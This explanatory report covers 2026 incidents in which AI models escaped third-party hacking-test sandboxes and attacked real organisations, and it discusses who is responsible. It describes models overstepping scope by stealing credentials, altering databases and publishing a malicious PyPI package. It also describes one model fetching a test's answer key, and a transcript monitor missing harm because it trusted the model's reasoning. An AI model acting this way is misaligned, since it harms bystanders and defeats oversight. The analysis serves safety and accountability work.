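# Containing AI models during third-party evaluations, and who is responsible when containment fails

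## How outside testing of AI models works, and what a sandbox is meant to do

Third-party evaluation of an AI model is testing by someone other than its developer, the company that built it (for example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or Google). The evaluator can be a company, a non-profit or a government institute. Some evaluations test a model's ability to hack. The evaluator gives the model a computer and a target, instructs it to break in, and records how far it gets. The attack takes place inside a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program or model can reach and change. In 2026, containment failed in several of these tests, and models from at least three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, reached the systems of organisations that were not involved in the tests.

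Deciding who is responsible when containment fails requires some knowledge of how a test is set up, because the developer, the evaluator and the makers of the underlying software each handle a different part of it.

### Why developers test for hacking ability, and why outsiders take part

A developer runs hacking tests before release to decide whether to release the model at all, and with what restrictions. Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company, builds such tests for AI developers and governments. Its 2024 guide, *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, sets out four steps in a fixed order. The tester names the decision, describes how attackers might use the model (people with no security background building professional attack tools, for instance), picks the skills such an attack would require, and sets the level at which each skill becomes dangerous. Irregular prefers to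 define that level as a capability, such as a score on a given test, rather than as an amount of risk, because experts can mostly agree on whether a model reached a score. It is harder to agree on how dangerous that score makes the model, and Irregular would rather debate that before the test than after it.

Developers do much of this work in-house. Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 hacking exercises named Cybench and has added others since, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It also brings in outside partners because they offer more varied test environments than it could build alone and assess its models independently. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it opened its laboratories to four outside groups in November 2026, saying it hoped they would "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted in ITPro's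 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. There is some evidence that outsiders do find such failures. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI was looking for weaknesses in a product rather than measuring a model's hacking ability, but the case for outside testing is much the same.

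Government institutes have access to national-security expertise that commercial testers lack, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators can draw on it when they judge a risk. Evaluators' access to models depends largely on agreements with developers. OpenAI's arrangements with CAISI and AISI are voluntary. In August 2026, the White House was asking American developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under a framework whose details it did not plan to publish, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Developers that admit evaluators by agreement can also negotiate how the tests run.

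### Why the safeguards come off

The public version of a model usually runs behind classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block those that look like misuse. For a hacking test, the developer often switches the classifiers off, a configuration known as reduced safeguards. With them on, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the classifiers stopped the model from using it. The developer needs to know which, because a determined attacker may find a way around the classifiers.

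A model tested without classifiers still has the safety training that shapes its own behaviour. Anthropic distinguishes it from a "helpful-only" version, which lacks that training and which Anthropic also uses in some tests. In the evaluations that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the monitoring it normally uses to catch misuse was also absent, so the model was both more dangerous and harder to watch. Anthropic accepts that testing in this way is safe only if the environment contains the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, similarly treats sandboxes as the protection during research and misuse safeguards as the protection after public release.

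### One run, from prompt to transcript

The standard exercise is the capture-the-flag task, which human security trainees also practise. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, on a target machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. An evaluation run is one attempt by one model at one task.

At the start of a run, the evaluator's software sets up a small private network with a computer for the model to work from and at least one target. The model then receives a prompt with a fictional scenario and an objective, but usually no prescribed method. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August 2026, describes a scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company to reach a protected database. The prompt includes the company's name and its internal network addresses. A prompt may also set out the scope, meaning the systems and actions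 that the test authorises, and may state whether the model has internet access. The prompt cannot enforce these limits, so a model told that it has no internet access can still reach the internet if the network allows it.

The run then proceeds as a loop. The model writes a command, a controlling program passes it into the sandbox, a machine there executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. The model itself runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from 2025, describes this separation in Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which also stays outside and sends in only what the model submits for execution. The loop can last hundreds of turns. It ends when the model produces the flag, when it reaches a limit on time or messages, or when someone stops it. The run leaves a transcript of the prompt, the commands, their results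 and any reasoning the model wrote down.

Scoring is simple because the model either has the flag or does not, but the score doesn't show how the model got it. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which the US testing firm Frontier Security found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had fetched a test's answer key from the code-sharing site GitHub instead of solving the task. Someone has to read the transcript to notice this, and there are many transcripts. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more within 48 to 72 hours, on the model awaiting release and at least one older model for comparison.

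A cyber range is a simulated computer network for attack exercises, with many machines instead of one vulnerable server. Irregular recommends capture-the-flag tasks for testing narrow skills, such as finding and exploiting one flaw, and simulated networks for following an attack from end to end or testing how a model moves from one machine to the next. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) adds that a range lets analysts set how much access the attacker starts with, observe the defenders' response and replay a break-in. The two formats overlap. According to OpenAI's 2026 statement on third-party cyber evaluations, the agents (models that act through tools over many steps) in the range that AISI used in July 2026 had to break into three connected environments and then retrieve a final flag.

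### The layers of a sandbox and who controls them

People use the word "sandbox" in two ways. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, defines it as an isolated environment without internet access. AISI's definition has no such condition, and AISI has run sandboxed tests with internet access. A sandbox that meets AISI's definition may protect the evaluator's own systems very well but do nothing for a bystander organisation, meaning one outside the test whose systems or staff the model reaches. When AISI released its toolkit in 2025, its main worry was that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure. Irregular concedes that the tools available for protecting third parties from an automated attacker on the inside are limited.

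The innermost layer is the container or virtual machine where the model's commands run. A container isolates a program but shares the core of the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system, which isolates the program more strongly, and AISI's toolkit offers this option for high-risk tests. The evaluator chooses which to use and configures it, while a software supplier writes the isolation software and fixes its flaws.

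The network boundary is the set of rules for which connections may leave the machines. An evaluator can block all connections, permit only a short list of addresses (an allowlist), or leave the internet open. Allowlists can leave openings that are hard to notice. Frontier Security had blocked most of the web, but its allowlist included GitHub so that software packages could be maintained, and Kimi K3 found its answers there.

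Testing involves several kinds of credentials. The developer gives the evaluator keys for calling the model, including permission to use it without filters. The evaluator plants fictional passwords in the exercise for the model to find. Real passwords and access tokens should be kept out of the model's reach, because a model that has one can enter a real system without having to defeat its security.

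Test machines also need software, which a sealed machine cannot download. Evaluators therefore use shared services such as a package mirror, a server that stores copies of public software libraries and supplies them inside the sandbox. The mirror has to fetch those copies from outside, so it often has a network connection that the test machines lack. A flaw in the mirror can give a model a way out of the sandbox, as happened in July 2026 in an in-house OpenAI test. The supplier is responsible for the mirror's code, but whoever runs the test decides where to place the mirror and what else it can reach.

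Monitoring means watching network traffic and transcripts, preferably during the run. Ordinary security alarms are of limited use because hacking tests set them off by design. Irregular reports that existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate attacks as problems, so a useful monitor has to account for the design of the particular test. The evaluator sees the network traffic, and both the developer and the evaluator may see the transcripts. Anthropic says that it and its partner could each have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

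The last safeguard is the ability to stop a run. The evaluator can shut down the machines, and a developer that hosts the model can cut off access to it. Whichever one acts has to know that something is wrong, and both need to have agreed on what counts as a reason to stop. OpenAI put stop conditions on the list of terms that it would review with outside testers in August 2026, along with isolation, credential handling, monitoring and incident notification.

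The usual division of control in a third-party test looks like this:

| Layer | Evaluator | Developer | Software supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | Chooses, configures and runs it | Can require a minimum standard | Writes and repairs the isolation software |
| Network boundary | Sets the rules on outgoing connections | Can approve or refuse internet access | Repairs flaws in firewall products |
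| Credentials | Plants fictional ones, keeps real ones away | Issues access to the model, with or without filters | Usually no part |
| Shared services | Installs, places and updates them | Usually no part | Writes the software and repairs its flaws |
| Monitoring | Watches traffic and transcripts | Can review transcripts it holds or receives | Supplies detection tools |
| Means to stop a run | Shuts down the machines | Withdraws the model | Usually no part |

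In an in-house test, the developer also takes on the evaluator's responsibilities. Outsiders then have trouble checking the work, because developers may not want to share their sandbox configurations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) predicts this reluctance, since the details are themselves a security risk. A developer that hires an evaluator depends on infrastructure it does not run, even if its list of permitted targets is flawless. The SC Media column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes this gap. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the security boundary includes tools, credentials, the execution environment and the response procedure. If so, no single party controls the whole boundary in a third-party test.

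### Realism against isolation

Real attackers use the internet to look up documentation, download tools and rent servers to attack from. A model tested without internet access may fail at a task that it could complete for a criminal who has it, and the developer would then release the model based on a test that underestimated its abilities. Irregular argues for this reason that some tests need controlled internet access, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, makes the same case in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). AISI gave its agents internet access in July 2026 for a similar reason.

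The case for sealing the sandbox is older than Irregular's argument against it. TNW (2026) pointed out that security researchers have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that the malware they study cannot hurt anyone outside. It added that Irregular has a stake in the question, since its own misconfigurations had let models onto the internet. That is a reason to examine Irregular's argument closely, but it does not refute it. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told Insurance Journal that models are already on the internet during tests, "intentionally or not". This is a weaker argument, because accidental access in past tests is not a reason to allow access in future ones.

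How much internet access a test requires depends on what the model needs it for. If the model only needs tools, a package mirror or a narrow allowlist is often enough. To test whether it can run a campaign through rented servers and public websites, the evaluator has to imitate those services or let the model use real ones. AISI had opened the internet mainly so that agents could fetch tools. It later paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its internet controls and added live monitoring, and on 1 October 2026 it announced that it could resume most evaluation work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). So at least one evaluator thinks most of its testing can go ahead without unrestricted access. Comparing the same model's scores on the same range with and without an open connection would show more clearly than general arguments whether tests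 need open access.

Another drawback of realism is that evaluators can rely less on a model to notice when it has left the test. Test designers fill their scenarios with lifelike names and details, so a model that encounters a real company cannot conclude from its realistic appearance that it has left the exercise. Anthropic makes this point about its own tests. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

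### Three kinds of containment failure

A containment failure happens whenever a model under test acts on systems outside the test's scope. This can occur in three ways, which a few invented examples illustrate.

An open path is a connection that someone should have closed but left open. For example, a technician might open a practice network's firewall to install an update and forget to close it. While scanning for its target, the model could find a dental clinic's booking server and copy part of the patient list without breaking through any barrier.

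In a sandbox escape, the model defeats a barrier that was working. For example, the firewall might be blocking outside connections as intended, but the model discovers an unknown flaw in the virtual-machine software, takes over the host computer and reads the files of another customer in the same data centre.

In an out-of-scope action, the model does something the test did not authorise, using access that the evaluator gave it. For example, if the evaluator allowed web access for downloading tools, the model would be acting out of scope if it posed as a customer and wrote to a real router manufacturer's support desk to obtain a password.

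Real cases do not always fit a single category. Kimi K3's use of a permitted connection for an unpermitted purpose looks like an out-of-scope action, but it also looks like an open path, because a tighter allowlist would have closed the connection. ComplexDiscovery treats the case as a failure of test integrity and outbound network control, not of containment.

The type of failure affects whose decisions need explaining. A check before the run could have found an open path, so the questions are who configured the network and who was supposed to verify it. An escape through an unknown flaw raises questions about the supplier's code and about the decision to contain a capable hacking model with only one barrier. An out-of-scope action involves no broken barrier. The evaluator has to explain why it gave the model access and how clearly it stated the limits, and the developer has to explain why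 its model exceeded them. If the model used an open path, its conduct is harder to judge when the prompt had told it that everything it could reach was simulated.

### Four senses of responsibility

Even when the facts are settled, "who is responsible?" can mean four things. In the dental clinic case, the forgotten firewall rule and the model's attack together caused the intrusion, which implicates the evaluator that employs the technician and perhaps the developer that trained the model.

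Several parties could have prevented the intrusion. The evaluator could have tested the connection before the run. The developer could have asked for proof that the network was closed, or read the transcripts as they came in. The clinic could have chosen a better password, but hardly anyone would blame it for the intrusion, so being able to prevent a failure is not the same as being at fault. It does show where repairs would help. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a statement about repairs and not an admission of legal liability. The same post said that many factors had contributed.

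A duty to report comes from a statute or a contract, and it can apply to someone who did nothing wrong. Depending on the country, the clinic may have to tell its patients and a regulator about the lost data, while the evaluator that left the firewall open may have to notify only the developer that hired it.

Who has to pay is another separate question. The developer and the evaluator can agree that one will cover the other's losses, but the clinic never signed that agreement and would have to rely on the general law. The relevant contract terms for the 2026 incidents are not public, according to ComplexDiscovery. Measures such as restricting outbound connections and continuous monitoring are recognised good practice but not yet a settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations.

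## Anthropic's models in a test environment run by Irregular, April to July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude, its family of AI models, had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, starting in April. The tests were part of Anthropic's own pre-release evaluations but ran in an environment Irregular had built. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, and withdrew part of what it had said in July about the models' reasoning.

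### How Anthropic found the break-ins

Anthropic did not notice the break-ins as they happened. It looked for them after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found six affected runs, which it grouped into three incidents. Two of the three affected organisations had detected nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

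In all six runs, Anthropic's prompt incorrectly described the environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, which published its own account in August.

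Anthropic's post does not explain what the two companies had misunderstood. The mistake would be mainly Irregular's if it promised a sealed environment and delivered an open one, but mainly Anthropic's if Anthropic assumed the environment was sealed when Irregular had never promised that.

### Opus 4.7 and the company with a fictional target's name

For one exercise, Irregular invented a company with nearly the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into the fictional company's chat application and find the name of a particular user. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company, found the real company's web application on the internet and attacked it.

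In four runs of the exercise, the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, meaning records from a live system. Anthropic called this the most serious impact of the three incidents. In an alignment assessment published in September, Anthropic said that in the closely studied run, the most aggressive of the four, the model had also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user account. It stopped only when the company's server no longer responded.

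In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop on its own in any of the runs.

For the September assessment, Anthropic's researchers interrupted the transcript at different points and questioned the model. In 89% of cases it answered that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. When they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had no such permission. It raised the matter unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

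The researchers also edited the transcript and let Opus 4.7 continue from there. With no edits, it acted against the real site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed this (67%). Adding a notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read, without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. So the model was right that its target was real but wrong about whether it had permission.

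### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Claude Mythos 5's exercise included a document with instructions for a fictional company's employees to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package did not exist. The model created a malicious one under that name and published it, expecting its target to install it. But it had published to the real PyPI, where anyone could download the package.

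The package stayed online for just under an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

The model needed an account to publish anything, and it spent most of the session trying to get one. It looked for a phone number, tried to find money to pay for one, and eventually registered through a free email service. Anthropic said in July that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

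Accounts differ on who stopped the package. Anthropic says PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. In his newsletter *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) links to his story in the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, which credits a man from Vienna. Hakan also reports that an outsider had identified the package, apparently by early August, although Anthropic had not named it.

Mythos 5 considered early on that the internet might be real, and wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would then be an attack on real systems and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then rejected that possibility because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign of staging. When the security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

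In July, Anthropic accepted that the model had believed this, but the company's later experiments gave it reason to doubt that. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them real. During the run itself, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real only three times (about 1% of the time). It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly but seldom did so while working on the task.

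The researchers then replayed the point where the model was about to commit to publishing, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays with these signs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. It stopped publishing by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of those replays.

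Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers told it that its answer was private (27% versus 13%). Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal state directly. These tools gave weak signs of doubts that the model had not written down, but Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

### The research model that stopped

The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5. The model was attacking its intended target when the environment shut the target machine down after 24 hours, the limit in the machine's settings. The model searched for the missing machine and ended up on the internet. It tested whether this was the real internet and wrote about the question at length, but concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

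The model then scanned about 9,000 targets. It assumed that machines near its lost target belonged to other competitors in the exercise, tried to get into several, and succeeded with one. It downloaded files there and installed a script for remote control. Later it found a real company's name, concluded the target was real and out of scope, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop once it recognised a real target, though it cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. But in the September replays, when the researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later, but Anthropic does not know how likely that was.

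In another replay, the researchers told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It gave up every time, within four turns of discovering its target had gone. The model might therefore never have attacked anyone if the exercise had offered a clear way to quit.

### The fourth incident

Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The September post does not name the partner that built the exercise, but the partner was the same as in the other three incidents, so it was Irregular. Anthropic supplied the harness, the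 software that connects the model to the environment.

The model accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

In between, it kept looking for the flag. It got into a third party's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model had used up its allotted text. The model never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. It mostly treated the machines as part of the exercise, and in only about 1% of its reasoning steps considered that they might belong to someone uninvolved.

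Anthropic is less worried about this model's behaviour than about the others', mainly because this model tried to quit. That attempt also makes the incident reflect worse on Anthropic's part in running the tests. The incident also means that at least one of Irregular's exercises had an open connection about six months before either company noticed.

After finding this incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. In October, Anthropic disclosed less severe cases in which Claude models had sent the police a false tip about a murder and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider's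 *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg.

### What either side could have checked

Anthropic's July post lists several measures that might have prevented the three incidents or made them less likely:

- checking every route to the internet before the tests began;
- monitoring the evaluation logs in real time;
- reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly;
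- telling Claude in the prompt that it did have internet access.

Checking the connections would have been the most reliable safeguard, because it does not depend on what the model does. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred in a properly isolated environment. Irregular was better placed to check the connections, but Anthropic could have asked for the results before stating in the prompt that there was no connection.

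Nolan quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido Security, who was troubled by the apparent lack of real-time monitoring. Monitoring would have helped only if the monitor was hard to mislead. Anthropic later tried one of its existing monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, it flagged about half. Anthropic says the live monitors it has since built reliably catch this behaviour. A simple alarm on outgoing network traffic would not have relied on the model's reasoning.

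Whether a better prompt would have helped is harder to assess. None of the prompts said which systems were in scope, and Anthropic wrote in July that Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if they had. The September experiments only partly support this. When the researchers inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped 90% of the time, but with three turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped only 40% of the time. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the beginning might have had little influence by the end. But the reminders came when the model was already pursuing its plan, and an instruction at the start could have kept it from forming one.

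### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It attributed them more to mistakes in how people set up or ran the test than to a fault in the models' own behaviour, such as pursuing a task in ways their developer would not want. Anthropic argued that the models had acted, "arguably reasonably", on false information about their environment. They were doing the task they had been given, and Anthropic saw no sign that any of them had a goal of its own.

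Anthropic and Irregular ran these tests together, but only Anthropic trained the models. Calling the incidents operational failures therefore divides responsibility between the two companies, while calling them alignment failures places most of it on Anthropic.

Opus 4.7's behaviour never fit Anthropic's argument well. The model accounted for four of the six runs, and the July post reported that it had recognised a real system in all four and carried on. Anthropic's explanation was that the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge. But the prompt had said there was no internet access, so when the model found a live company on the internet, it should have concluded that something had gone wrong with the test, and it had no good reason to infer permission.

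In September, Anthropic largely abandoned the July position. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5.

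A decision Anthropic made during training may partly explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with exercises on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure, and one without them. It had doubts about the quality of these exercises and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it without any involvement from Irregular. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

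Comparisons between models also count against a purely operational explanation. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of scope, and measured how often each model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 31%, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The older Opus 4.7 did so in only 22%, which doesn't fit well with the July suggestion that more advanced models behave better. The absolute rates are uncertain because the software running the exercise pushed models toward bad behaviour, and because models that wrote that everything was simulated were correct.

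Two later findings also suggest that the problem extended beyond Irregular's environment. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate AISI test in July to be severe. In a November test with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5 misused off-limits resources in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for Anthropic's latest models, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

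Still, the July view had some basis. None of the break-ins could have happened without the open connection. Several of Anthropic's experiments also suggest that simple changes to the tests, such as a working way to quit or an explicit statement that a real site was off limits, would have made a large difference. But a single label for all four incidents hides that the operational explanation fits some better than others. It fits best for the early Opus 4.6, which tried to stop and could not, and worst for Mythos 5, because strong evidence of a real target barely changed how often it went ahead.

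### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

Anthropic attributed its promise to approach the fixes in this way to a blameless postmortem culture, the engineering practice of reviewing a failure without looking for someone to punish. This is generous to Irregular, but the words "as if" understate Anthropic's own responsibility. Anthropic wrote that there was no internet access without checking. Its harness prevented Opus 4.6 from quitting, and it decided how to train Mythos 5.

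Anthropic could not make other repairs directly, because Irregular chose the fictional company's name and built the environment with the open connection. Anthropic can influence such choices only as a customer, by setting conditions and withholding its models from partners that do not meet them. It has since introduced requirements for partners that test pre-release models without safeguards. It could have done so before the incidents, when it was already relying on Irregular's environment to contain models without safeguards.

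### METR's investigation

Nearly all the evidence about the models' reasoning comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify its experiments' outputs, and says its staff could not check every classification by hand. An outside investigation could test the findings.

Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR, and announced a signed agreement in September. METR would have access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement was to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by late November 2026.

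Two other METR publications from that autumn are easy to confuse with this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's research is progressing is separate from its work on the hacking incidents.

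Both publications do show how much the terms of access matter. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but redacted nothing. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it did redact parts of the November report, which limited the detail METR could give about its estimates. Anthropic did not say in its September post whether it can do the same with the incident investigation.

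METR has said that investigators of such incidents should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Anthropic said in July that the planned review would include access to the models, which would let METR repeat the replays. Neither of Anthropic's posts mentions giving METR the training data. Without that data, METR would have difficulty finding the root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Anthropic looked for the cause in the model's training and could not identify it.

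## The same evaluator and other developers: OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic could search only its own transcripts, but Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. By 18 September 2026, OpenAI, Meta and Google had each confirmed that one of their models had broken into outside systems during an Irregular test. In all three cases, the model had used an internet connection it should not have had.

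### Irregular and its customers

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. They had met at debating championships, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Lahav, the chief executive, had worked in AI research at IBM, and Nevo, the chief technology officer, in Google's research department. In September 2025 they announced $80 million in funding, led by Sequoia and Redpoint, at a valuation of $450 million, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026). Estimates of the company's staff range from about 35 to 45.

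Developers give Irregular, a small company, access to models they have not yet released. Irregular says its work has influenced the testing of OpenAI's GPT-4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 and of Anthropic's Claude 4, and it lists Google as a customer. Its staff score how well a model hacks and then recommend safeguards against misuse. Sometimes they set the model an impossible task and score the techniques it tries, as The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* explains. Such a task is a sensible way to measure persistence in a sealed environment, but if there is an open connection, the only place left for the model to look for a solution is outside.

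### How one search reached four developers

Anthropic told Irregular about the Claude break-ins on Monday 27 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that it had also been affected. An Irregular spokesperson later said the company had informed all affected developers by the end of July.

Luck played a large part in the discovery of these break-ins. Irregular alerted its other customers only after hearing from Anthropic, which had begun its own search after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI therefore learned through two other companies of a second break-in by its models, eight days after announcing the first. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI, Meta or Google had noticed these break-ins before Irregular told them.

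**OpenAI** published its account on 4 August. Its models were doing capture-the-flag tasks and had been told they had no internet access. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real domain. The model exploited a basic security flaw in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI reported Irregular's finding that the damage did not extend beyond the site's own data, but Irregular had not finished its audit. OpenAI did not name the model or give the date of the test.

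OpenAI also wrote that the model had mistaken the site for part of the simulation, but offered no evidence for this. In September, Anthropic had to withdraw a similar claim about its own models after testing it.

**Meta** followed with a short statement on 5 August, saying its model had exploited a flaw in "a third-party service", quoted in Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026). Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts. It did not name the model at first. The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

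More details had emerged by November. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that the test took place in early July, before the model's release, and that the model read information on the website and changed its database. Meta's security team established this by reviewing more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

Two days after Meta's first statement, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company a letter questioning its sandboxing, its anomaly detection and its procedure for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. Meta controlled the authorisation, but the sandbox that failed belonged to Irregular, so Meta could answer for it only by explaining what guarantees it had asked Irregular for and whether it had checked them.

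**Google** disclosed nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September that Gemini, its family of models, had broken into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. Google confirmed the report on 18 September. The model had to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and it guessed a password to get into the real company's service. It also searched the web for the name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them to enter more systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Gemini reportedly took no information from any of the companies (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

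According to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Google had made sure the three companies knew. Hindustan Times reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had notified "authorities", which would be a different and more formal step.

### Google's reason for staying silent

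Google said it had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini had stopped by itself in all three cases, and Google did not regard the model's behaviour as misalignment. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* adds that Gemini stopped once it had identified the companies as real.

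If that is right, Gemini behaved better than Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised a real company and carried on. Three stops out of three are also better evidence of reliable behaviour than the single stop by Anthropic's research model, which seldom backed off promptly when replayed from the same point. But Google gave its account in statements to journalists, without the transcripts or replays an outsider would need to judge how reliable the behaviour is. Gemini also stopped only after it had entered the three companies' systems. Stopping at that point limits the damage from an intrusion but does not prevent it, and the companies had an interest in knowing about the intrusion even though Gemini stopped.

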